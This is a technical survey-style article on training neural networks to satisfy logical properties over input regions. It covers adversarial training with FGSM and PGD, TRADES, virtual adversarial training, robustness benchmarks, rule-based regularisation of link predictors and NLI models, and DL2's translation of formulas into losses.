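# Training neural networks to satisfy properties over regions of inputs, and how this relates to adversarial training

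## What it means to train a network toward a statement about all inputs in a region

Property-driven training is a family of methods for training a neural network to obey a stated rule as well as to fit example data. The rule, called a property or specification when written in logical form, usually concerns a whole region of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) describes the family as "a set of methods that train neural networks directly on a specification". Adversarial training, a common way to make image classifiers resist small malicious changes to their inputs, handles one such property. Later methods let an engineer write other properties in a logical language and translate them into a quantity that training can reduce.

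### Networks, losses and two gradients

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input might be the brightness of every pixel, and the output a score for each possible label. Adjustable numbers inside the function, called weights, determine which output each input produces. The notation $f_\theta$ stands for the network with weights $\theta$.

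Training starts from examples, each an input $x$ with its desired output $y$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's output is from $y$. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy. The last step of the computation converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, $-\log p_y$. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

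$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the examples come from. In practice it is the average over the training set.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find such weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The training program repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, keeping the examples fixed.

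Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient with respect to the input shows which pixels to brighten or darken to raise the loss, and attacks on neural networks use this second gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines the two in one training procedure, which searches for inputs that raise the loss within its search for weights that lower it.

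### The general form of a property

Many of the properties that engineers care about share one form, which Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write as

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

or in words: for all inputs $x$, if $P(x)$ holds then $Q(f(x))$ holds. $P$ is the precondition, which picks out the inputs that the property covers. Together those inputs make up the input region. $Q$ is the postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy there. An input in the region at which the postcondition fails is a counterexample, and a single one makes the property false.

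Take first a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose one image shows a 7. The precondition admits every image in which each of the 784 pixels lies within some small distance epsilon of its original value. This region is the epsilon-ball around the image, although with distance measured pixel by pixel it has the shape of a cube. The postcondition is that the label "7" keeps the highest score. (This is one of several things that people mean by robustness.)

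A different sort of property comes from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice (weak or strong left, weak or strong right, and "clear of conflict"). The highest score marks the worst advice. One property, as Flinkow and colleagues state it, is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the controller's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The precondition sets a lower and an upper bound for each input, so the region is a hyper-rectangle, a box in five dimensions,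 which is not centred on a data point.

The third example is a bank's network that approves or rejects loan applications. A fairness property might require the same decision for any two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Here $x$ stands for a pair of applications, and the postcondition compares the network's two outputs.

The aircraft property excludes one ranking of the advice and allows the others, and the loan property allows either two approvals or two rejections. Neither property specifies a correct answer for each input, so a training set, which consists of inputs with correct answers, cannot directly express either one.

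### Why example data do not settle the question

Training evaluates the loss at finitely many points, while the property covers infinitely many. For this reason, Cordeiro and colleagues give robustness as an example of a property that networks cannot learn from data alone. Very different functions can agree on every training example and differ in between. Adding a penalty for each training example that violates the property does not solve this, because the network may then satisfy the property at all of those points and violate it a short distance away. It is also impossible to list all the inputs that matter, since the cube around a single MNIST image has $2^{784}$ corners, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

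High test accuracy is little evidence that a network satisfies a property throughout a region. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST classifier in the ordinary way to 99.56% accuracy. They then changed each pixel of each test image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to search for an input where the probability of the correct digit was at or below a fixed threshold. They found such an input around every test image.

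A search of this kind can at least show that counterexamples exist. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) went further and ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove or disprove a property for a whole region. They tested whether the correct digit keeps the highest score when every pixel may change by up to 0.2. Their ordinarily trained MNIST networks averaged 97.6% test accuracy over five runs, but the verifier disproved the property for every test image they checked.

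### From "for all" to "the worst case"

Training minimizes a number, so a statement about all inputs in a region first has to be turned into a number. Fischer and colleagues start with the aim of choosing weights that make the property hold throughout the region for as many examples as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the number of examples for which the region contains a counterexample. They then use a function that equals 1 at a counterexample and 0 everywhere else. Its maximum over the region is 1 if a counterexample exists and 0 if none does, so the aim becomes to minimize the average of that maximum over the examples.

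Gradient descent cannot work with this function directly. It is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. The remedy is to replace it with a loss $\ell_Q$ that is zero where the postcondition holds and grows with the size of the violation. If the postcondition is that class 7 must score at least as high as class 1, a suitable loss is $\max(0,\, s_1 - s_7)$, where $s_1$ and $s_7$ are the two scores. For longer formulas with "and", "or" and "not", a set of translation rules called a differentiable logic builds the loss piece by piece. With $R(x)$ for the input region that belongs to example $x$, the objective is

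$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x' \in R(x)} \ell_Q\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

This objective selects the weights that minimize the highest loss anywhere in each example's region $R(x)$, averaged over the data. It replaces the requirement that every input be acceptable with a requirement that the worst input be acceptable. For a property like the aircraft one, $R(x)$ is the same box for every example.

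Adversarial training has the same objective, with the ordinary prediction loss in place of $\ell_Q$ and an epsilon-ball as the region. Mądry and colleagues call the two parts of this objective the inner maximization and the outer minimization. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but if its highest value in the region is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half throughout, so the network classifies every input in the region correctly.

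In practice, training alternates between searching for a worst-case input and updating the weights. With the weights fixed, the training program searches the region for the input with the highest loss, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps on the input and moves it back into the region whenever it leaves. The program then holds that input fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss there. This update may create a new worst input elsewhere in the region, so the search starts again for the next batch of examples. Because the search is approximate, it can miss the true maximum, in which case the weights improve at the input it found while a worse one remains.

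Most property-driven methods also keep the prediction loss on the original data. Without it, some properties have useless solutions: a network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly insensitive to small changes. Flinkow and colleagues therefore minimize a weighted sum, in which $\lambda$ sets the balance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, L(f_\theta(x),y) + (1-\lambda)\max_{x' \in R(x)} \ell_Q\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

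In one MNIST experiment, the required property was that the output change by at most 0.05 when each pixel changes by at most 0.3. Ordinary training gave 99.30% accuracy, and the property survived a PGD attack for 0.49% of test images. Training with a loss from DL2's translation rules lowered accuracy to 96.96% and raised the share that survived to 92.38%. This is a large gain for a modest loss of accuracy, but PGD can miss violations, so surviving the attack doesn't prove that the property holds throughout the region.

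### Three measures of success

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, use separate measures for how often an ordinary user of a trained network would run into a violation of the property, how easily an attacker can find one, and whether the property holds.

Sampled satisfaction, which they call constraint accuracy, is the share of randomly drawn inputs in the regions at which the postcondition holds. Attack-tested satisfaction, or constraint security, is the share of examples for which an attack such as PGD fails to produce a counterexample. Verified satisfaction, or constraint satisfaction, is the share of examples for which the postcondition holds at every point of the region. For a set $T$ of examples, with $S(x)$ for a random sample of $n$ points from the region and $A(x)$ for the input that the attack returns, the formulas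 are

$$\text{sampled} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbb{1}[Q(f(x'))]$$

$$\text{attack-tested} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}[Q(f(A(x)))]$$

$$\text{verified} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}[\forall x' \in R(x).\; Q(f(x'))]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Papers use the term "constraint accuracy" for different measures. For properties over regions, *DL2*, by Fischer and colleagues, uses it for a figure measured with adversarial attacks, which later papers call constraint security. Casadio and colleagues note the clash in a footnote and use "constraint accuracy" for results on random samples. A high constraint accuracy in *DL2* is therefore much stronger evidence that the network satisfies the property than the same figure in a later paper.

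Random samples miss counterexamples that occupy a small part of a large region. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) found that the postcondition held at 94.0% of random inputs for ordinarily trained networks, although the verifier disproved the property around every image it checked. The 94.0% figure is a fair estimate of how often the postcondition would hold for ordinary users, provided that the changes they meet really are random, but it is almost no evidence that the property holds for all inputs in a region.

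An attack searches for counterexamples more purposefully, but its result depends on how well it searches. If it fails, there may be no counterexample, or the attack may have missed one. In the same experiments, the team trained networks with a loss from Gödel logic, which reads "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum. An attack that used this same loss left 94.7% of test images without a counterexample. A second attack, guided by a different loss, left only 0.3%, so the first attack had missed counterexamples for almost all the images. The verifier could not prove the property for any of them. An attack-tested score can never be lower than the verified score on the same examples, and here it was 94.7 percentage points higher.

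Of the three, only verification answers the original question, and it takes a lot of computation. Flinkow and colleagues used deliberately small networks, checked a random subset of the test images, and stopped each attempt after 30 seconds. For MNIST networks trained with DL2's loss, the verifier proved the property for 10.4% of the checked images and reached no verdict on another 26.4%, so the property held for between 10.4% and 36.8% of them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons were still a challenge for verifiers.

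A completed proof also has limits. Its result is only yes or no, so a network that breaks the rule slightly at one point counts the same as one that breaks it everywhere. Cordeiro and colleagues add that verifiers may reason about exact real numbers while the running network rounds its arithmetic, so the proof may concern a slightly different function from the one in use. The proof also covers only the regions someone specified. Small balls around known images are a stand-in for all the images the network will receive, a set that usually has no precise mathematical definition.

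## Adversarial training up to 2018: one property, trained by searching around each example

### From adversarial examples to a one-step attack

Adversarial training grew out of the search for counterexamples to one property, that the correct label keeps the highest score throughout a small region around each image. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes to an image could make a classifier give the wrong label. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Several networks with different architectures or training data often misclassified the same altered image.

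Their method searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets it out, the problem was

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x-x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x')=l,\;\; x'\in[0,1]^n$$

where $C(x')$ is the label that the network gives to $x'$, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The condition on the label makes this hard to solve. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimized $c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x')$, whose second term shrinks as the network comes to favour label $l$. They tried different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that worked. They also proposed training on the altered images, but the search was too slow to run for every image in a large dataset.

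A much faster attack came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It fixes the size of the change in advance and takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and keeps only its sign, +1 or −1, for each pixel. Almost every pixel then moves by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss.

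"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that the attack works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model, shifting each input by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by epsilon times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and weights of average absolute value 0.1, a change of 0.25 per pixel raises the score by 19.6, because the small effects of all the pixels add up in the same direction.

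With epsilon at 0.25, an MNIST network trained normally misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on the average of the loss on each original image and the loss on its attacked version, recomputing the attack as the weights changed. The error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%, although the network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4%.

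They also trained networks on random noise of the same size. The error rate under attack was 86.2% after training with plus or minus epsilon added to each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn evenly from between those two values. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them gives little protection against changes that all push the network's output in the same direction. This is early evidence for training on harmful changes found by searching the region instead of on random samples from it.

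### A case in which the search is exact

For a linear classifier, the one-step attack finds the true worst input. Take two input coordinates, weights $w=(3,-1)$ and no constant term. The score is $w\cdot x$, and a positive score means label +1. The input $x=(1,1)$ has label $y=+1$ and a score of $3-1=2$. The margin $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the label is correct, is therefore also 2. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

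$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}) = \log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$$

If each coordinate can move by up to $\epsilon = 0.3$, the input region is the square where both coordinates lie between 0.7 and 1.3. Lowering the first coordinate lowers the score, since its weight is positive, and raising the second does the same, since its weight is negative. The worst input is therefore $x'=(0.7,\,1.3)$, with a score of $2.1-1.3=0.8$. The margin falls by $0.3\times(3+1)=1.2$, from 2 to 0.8, and the loss rises to $\log(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.371$.

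No other point in the square has a lower score, so this one calculation proves that the classifier labels the whole square correctly. The proof would fail at an epsilon of 0.5, where the worst margin reaches zero. The other three corners have scores of 1.4, 2.6 and 3.2. The four corners average 2, the same as the score at the centre, which is why random noise tends to miss the lowest scores.

For any linear classifier of this kind, the worst-case loss has a closed form:

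$$\max_{x'} L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training can minimize this expression without any search. Deep networks have no such formula, because their gradient changes as the input moves.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues treated the one-step attack as a crude approximation of the inner maximization and replaced it with PGD, a search that takes multiple steps. For an epsilon-ball, the algorithm is as follows.

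1. Draw a random starting point $x^0$ in the epsilon-ball around the example $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point $x^t$, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the region. Any coordinate that is now below $x_i-\epsilon$ or above $x_i+\epsilon$ goes back to that limit, and pixels also stay within the valid brightness range.
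5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. For a stronger attack, restart from other random points and keep the input with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

During training, Mądry and colleagues used one random start each time an example came up, since the example would get a new start the next time. On MNIST they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with an epsilon of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each weight update on CIFAR-10 therefore needs seven gradient computations for the search and one for the weights, while ordinary training needs only the one for the weights.

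PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but not the highest in the region. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many widely separated points with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. The experiment supports this for the networks they tried, but it cannot rule out a rare input with much higher loss that gradient steps seldom reach.

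Their results for the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks show how much the choice of search matters. The figures are test accuracies in percent, with an epsilon of 8.

| Training method | Original images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified images altered by that attack more accurately than the originals, but it misclassified every image attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of inputs, and the network can overfit to them. Training against PGD made the network partly resistant to attack, but lowered its accuracy on the original images by about 8 points.

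MNIST was easier. The PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 98.8% on the original images and 95.6% under the one-step attack. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. An ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack.

Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training. The region can also be too large. If every MNIST pixel may move by more than 0.5, any image can become uniformly grey, so no classifier can keep the correct label throughout the region for every digit.

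### Why the weights can use the gradient at the found input

After the search, the training program updates the weights with the gradient taken at the input it found. It isn't obvious that this is right, since the worst input depends on the weights and may move when they change. Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967. Write the worst-case loss for one example as

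$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{x'\in R(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)$$

Suppose that the region is closed and bounded, that the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights that varies continuously, and that exactly one input $x^*$ in the region attains the maximum. Then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x^*),y)$$

with $x^*$ held fixed. The movement of the worst input drops out because $x^*$ is already a maximum: to a first approximation, no small shift within the region can raise the loss further.

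The linear example confirms this. At the fixed input (0.7, 1.3), the gradient with respect to the weights is about (−0.217, −0.403). Differentiating the closed formula for the worst-case loss gives the same gradient. A gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to (3.217, −0.597) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.371 to 0.206. It also lowers the sum of the absolute weights from 4 to 3.81, which limits how much any later attack can reduce the margin. An ordinary step, using the gradient at (1, 1), would raise the margin but leave that sum at 4.

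Deep networks break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. For example, many contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

A deeper problem arises when several inputs tie for the highest loss. The theorem then gives only the rate at which $\phi$ changes in a direction $h$, which is the largest value of $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L$ among the tied inputs. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of these inputs lowers the worst-case loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. Suppose two tied inputs have weight gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A small step against the first gradient,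 in the direction (−1, 0), lowers the first loss but raises the second twice as fast, so the worst-case loss rises however small the step. The direction (−1, −3) lowers both. Mądry and colleagues' proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but with ties it does not always fall in the opposite direction.

Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients from several adversarial examples to find a weight update that reduces the adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values. They say current theory cannot explain why.

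The third problem is that when the search stops short of the true maximum, the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. Mądry and colleagues answer that the input the search found is still the maximum of some smaller part of the region, so the update makes progress there. The worst-case loss over the whole region may still rise. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at a non-optimal point is zero, so training stops while the worst-case loss is still high.

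*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) restores some of the theory by proving a convergence guarantee for searches that come within a set tolerance of the maximum. Ordinary PGD training does not check whether its searches come that close, so the main evidence that it works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily throughout training.

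### Penalizing movement instead of wrong labels

The methods so far compare the network's output at the attacked input with the correct label. A second group compares it with the network's output at the original input, so the property being trained is that the output barely changes, rather than that the label stays correct. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced this approach to make better use of unlabelled data.

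The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the lists are equal and positive otherwise. Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the network's class probabilities at $x$. In the fuller version by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, each update looks for the displacement $r^*$ that changes the output most, and then penalizes the change:

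$$r^*(x)=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(x+r)\big)$$

$$\min_\theta\;\; \text{average labelled loss}\;+\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+r^*(x))\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the current weights, which the update treats as constants, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all $N$ inputs, labelled or not.

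In the linear example, the prediction again changes most at (0.7, 1.3), where the probability of label +1 is 0.690, down from 0.881 at the original point. The divergence is about 0.101. If the true label were −1, the classifier would be wrong at both points but the penalty would still be 0.101, so only the labelled loss trains the network to predict the correct label.

The divergence has its minimum of zero at the original input, so the gradient there is also zero and gives the search no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient at that point, and rescale it to length epsilon. This is one round of power iteration, a standard way to approximate the direction in which a function curves most. More rounds brought no substantial improvement.

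The method was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, its test error was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% when the same penalty used random displacements. Searching for the worst direction, rather than choosing one at random, therefore improved accuracy on unperturbed images.

TRADES, by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, applies a similar penalty to defence against attacks. It starts from a division of the errors. An attack succeeds either because the network already misclassifies the original input, or because it classifies that input correctly but the input is within epsilon of the boundary between two classes. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

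$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(p_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in R(x)}L\big(p_\theta(x),p_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

In the second term, the output at the original input replaces the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a KL divergence. The weight $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$ in the original notation. The search is ordinary PGD on the second term, but starts from the example plus a little random noise to avoid the same zero gradient. Unlike in virtual adversarial training, in TRADES the weight update can change both outputs being compared.

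Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct label alternates from one interval of length epsilon to the next. A classifier that labels every original input correctly has 100% error under attack, because an attacker can always move an input into the neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. On real images the conflict is milder. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

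With a larger network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% under the same attack but had higher accuracy on unperturbed inputs (87.30% against 84.92%). Zhang and colleagues also used TRADES in their winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

### The level of robust accuracy since then

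Results from different attacks are hard to compare, so researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an epsilon of 8/255, essentially the setting that Mądry and colleagues used. The share of examples that a network classifies correctly under attack is usually called its robust accuracy.

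| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two early methods score about 3 points lower than under the 20-step attack, but they remain roughly 9 points apart. The best entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust models on this leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, so the top score is two years old.

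Robust overfitting is one likely reason extra data help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a PGD-trained network whose robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight steps), then falls as training continues. Further training against attacks around the training images can therefore make the network less robust to attacks around new images.

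Recent work still builds on the same procedure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with one-step training of a small network. It adds a safeguard against a sudden loss of robustness, which ruined half the runs trained without the safeguard. In its comparison, only a multi-step PGD method did better, and that method needed several times as much computation.

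All these figures come from testing the networks with attacks, so a new attack can lower them. The second entry on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, until a modified attack reduced its score to 73.10%. A much smaller network on the same list has a proved accuracy of 32.24%, close to its attack-tested accuracy of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of the original images correctly.

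## DL2 and its forerunners, 2017 to 2019: from one fixed property to a language of properties

### Searching for violations of logical rules

The methods up to TRADES all train a network to satisfy one kind of property, that a small change to an input must not change the label or must barely change the output. In 2017, researchers working on knowledge graphs applied the same alternation of search and weight update to logical rules. A knowledge graph is a database of facts, such as IS-A(cat, feline), that each connect two entities by a relation. A link predictor is a network that scores possible facts to fill in missing ones. It represents each entity by a list of numbers, called its embedding. Because it scores each fact separately, it may give high scores to IS-A(cat, feline) and IS-A(feline, animal) but a low score to IS-A(cat, animal), which follows from the other two.

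Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, trained such networks to respect rules of the form "if the body holds, then the head holds". The body can join several facts with "and", and its score is the lowest score among them. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \text{score(body)} - \text{score(head)}\big)$$

If the first two IS-A facts score 0.9 and 0.8 and the third scores 0.3, the loss is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

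The inner search starts from the embeddings of random entities, takes gradient steps that raise this loss, and projects the embeddings back into a permitted set, such as the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and 1. The resulting embeddings need not belong to any real entity. Earlier methods applied the rules to randomly chosen real entities, which often satisfied them already, leaving little to correct. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on known facts plus a multiple of the rule loss at the embeddings the search found.

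For some rules the worst case has a formula, as it does for the linear classifier. One link predictor, DistMult, scores relation $r$ between entities with embeddings $h$ and $h'$ as $\sum_i \theta_{r,i}\,h_i h'_i$. Take the rule that if a city is the capital of a country (relation $b$), the country contains the city (relation $r$). The body's score exceeds the head's by $\sum_i(\theta_{b,i}-\theta_{r,i})\,h_i h'_i$. Inside the cube, each product $h_i h'_i$ can take any value from 0 to 1. The maximum therefore sets it to 1 where the difference in weights is positive and to 0 elsewhere:

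$$\max_{h,h'} \text{loss} = \sum_i \max(0,\;\theta_{b,i}-\theta_{r,i})$$

When this sum is zero, the head scores at least as high as the body for every pair of embeddings in the cube, including those of entities not yet in the database. If embeddings must instead have length 1, the worst case is the largest absolute difference between the weights. That is zero only if the two relations have identical weights, so training would also impose the reverse rule, that every city in a country is its capital. On small artificial datasets, training with the formulas took about a fifth as long as training with the iterative search.

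Minervini and colleagues tested the iterative method on FB122, a set of facts about people, places and sports, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the network's ranking. The method raised the score of a predictor called ComplEx from 0.641 to 0.698. Most of the gain came from test facts that follow from the rules (0.887 to 0.984), while the score on the other facts barely changed (0.329 to 0.338). On WN18, a database of English word senses, the rules made no significant difference. They suggest that there was enough training data for the network to learn those rules unaided.

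A year later, Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, turned to natural language inference. In this task, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric: if sentence $a$ contradicts $b$, then $b$ contradicts $a$. The loss for this rule is

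$$\max\big(0,\; p(\text{contradiction}\mid a,b)-p(\text{contradiction}\mid b,a)\big)$$

It needs no label, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. The team trained three network designs on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and tested them on its training sentences. When a network found a contradiction between two sentences, it failed to find one with their order reversed in 9.84%, 16.70% or 46.17% of cases, depending on the design.

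Gradient steps cannot turn one sentence into another, so the search edits sentences directly. It changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and discards any result that a language model scores as too unlikely. The input region is the set of sentences that the model scores as likely enough.

To test the trained networks, Minervini and Riedel picked the 100 test pairs on which a given network was most inconsistent and included each in both orders. For a network design called DAM, adversarial training on five rules raised accuracy on its own worst pairs from 47.40% to 83.33%. The starting figure is low partly because the pairs were selected for that network's inconsistency. On pairs selected with a different network, accuracy still rose from 55.73% to 71.35%. Accuracy on the full SNLI test set barely changed, from 86.29% to 86.43%, so ordinary test accuracy reflected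 almost nothing of the violations or their repair.

### How DL2 turns a formula into a loss

These methods build a loss from the scores that a particular kind of network gives to facts or sentence pairs. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic"), which Fischer and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented in 2019, accepts formulas about any network. A formula consists of comparisons between terms, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A term can be any numerical expression that has a gradient almost everywhere, such as one class's score, the sum of several probabilities, or the distance between two outputs.

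The translation starts with the comparisons and builds up to the whole formula. In the table, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of a formula and $\xi$ is a positive constant. Fischer and colleagues set $\xi$ to 1 and found that it had little effect.

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| $t \le t'$ | $\max(t-t',\,0)$ |
| $t \ne t'$ | $\xi$ if $t=t'$, otherwise 0 |
| $t = t'$ | the loss of "$t \le t'$ and $t' \le t$" |
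| $t < t'$ | the loss of "$t \le t'$ and $t \ne t'$" |
| $A$ and $B$ | $\mathcal{L}(A)+\mathcal{L}(B)$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $\mathcal{L}(A)\cdot\mathcal{L}(B)$ |

"Not" has no row because a loss of zero can mean that a formula holds barely or by a wide margin, and the loss of its negation would have to distinguish these cases. DL2 instead pushes the negation inward until it reaches a comparison. "Not ($A$ and $B$)" becomes "(not $A$) or (not $B$)", and "not ($t \le t'$)" becomes "$t' < t$". As Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) explain in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, an implication, "if $A$ then $B$", becomes "(not $A$) or $B$".

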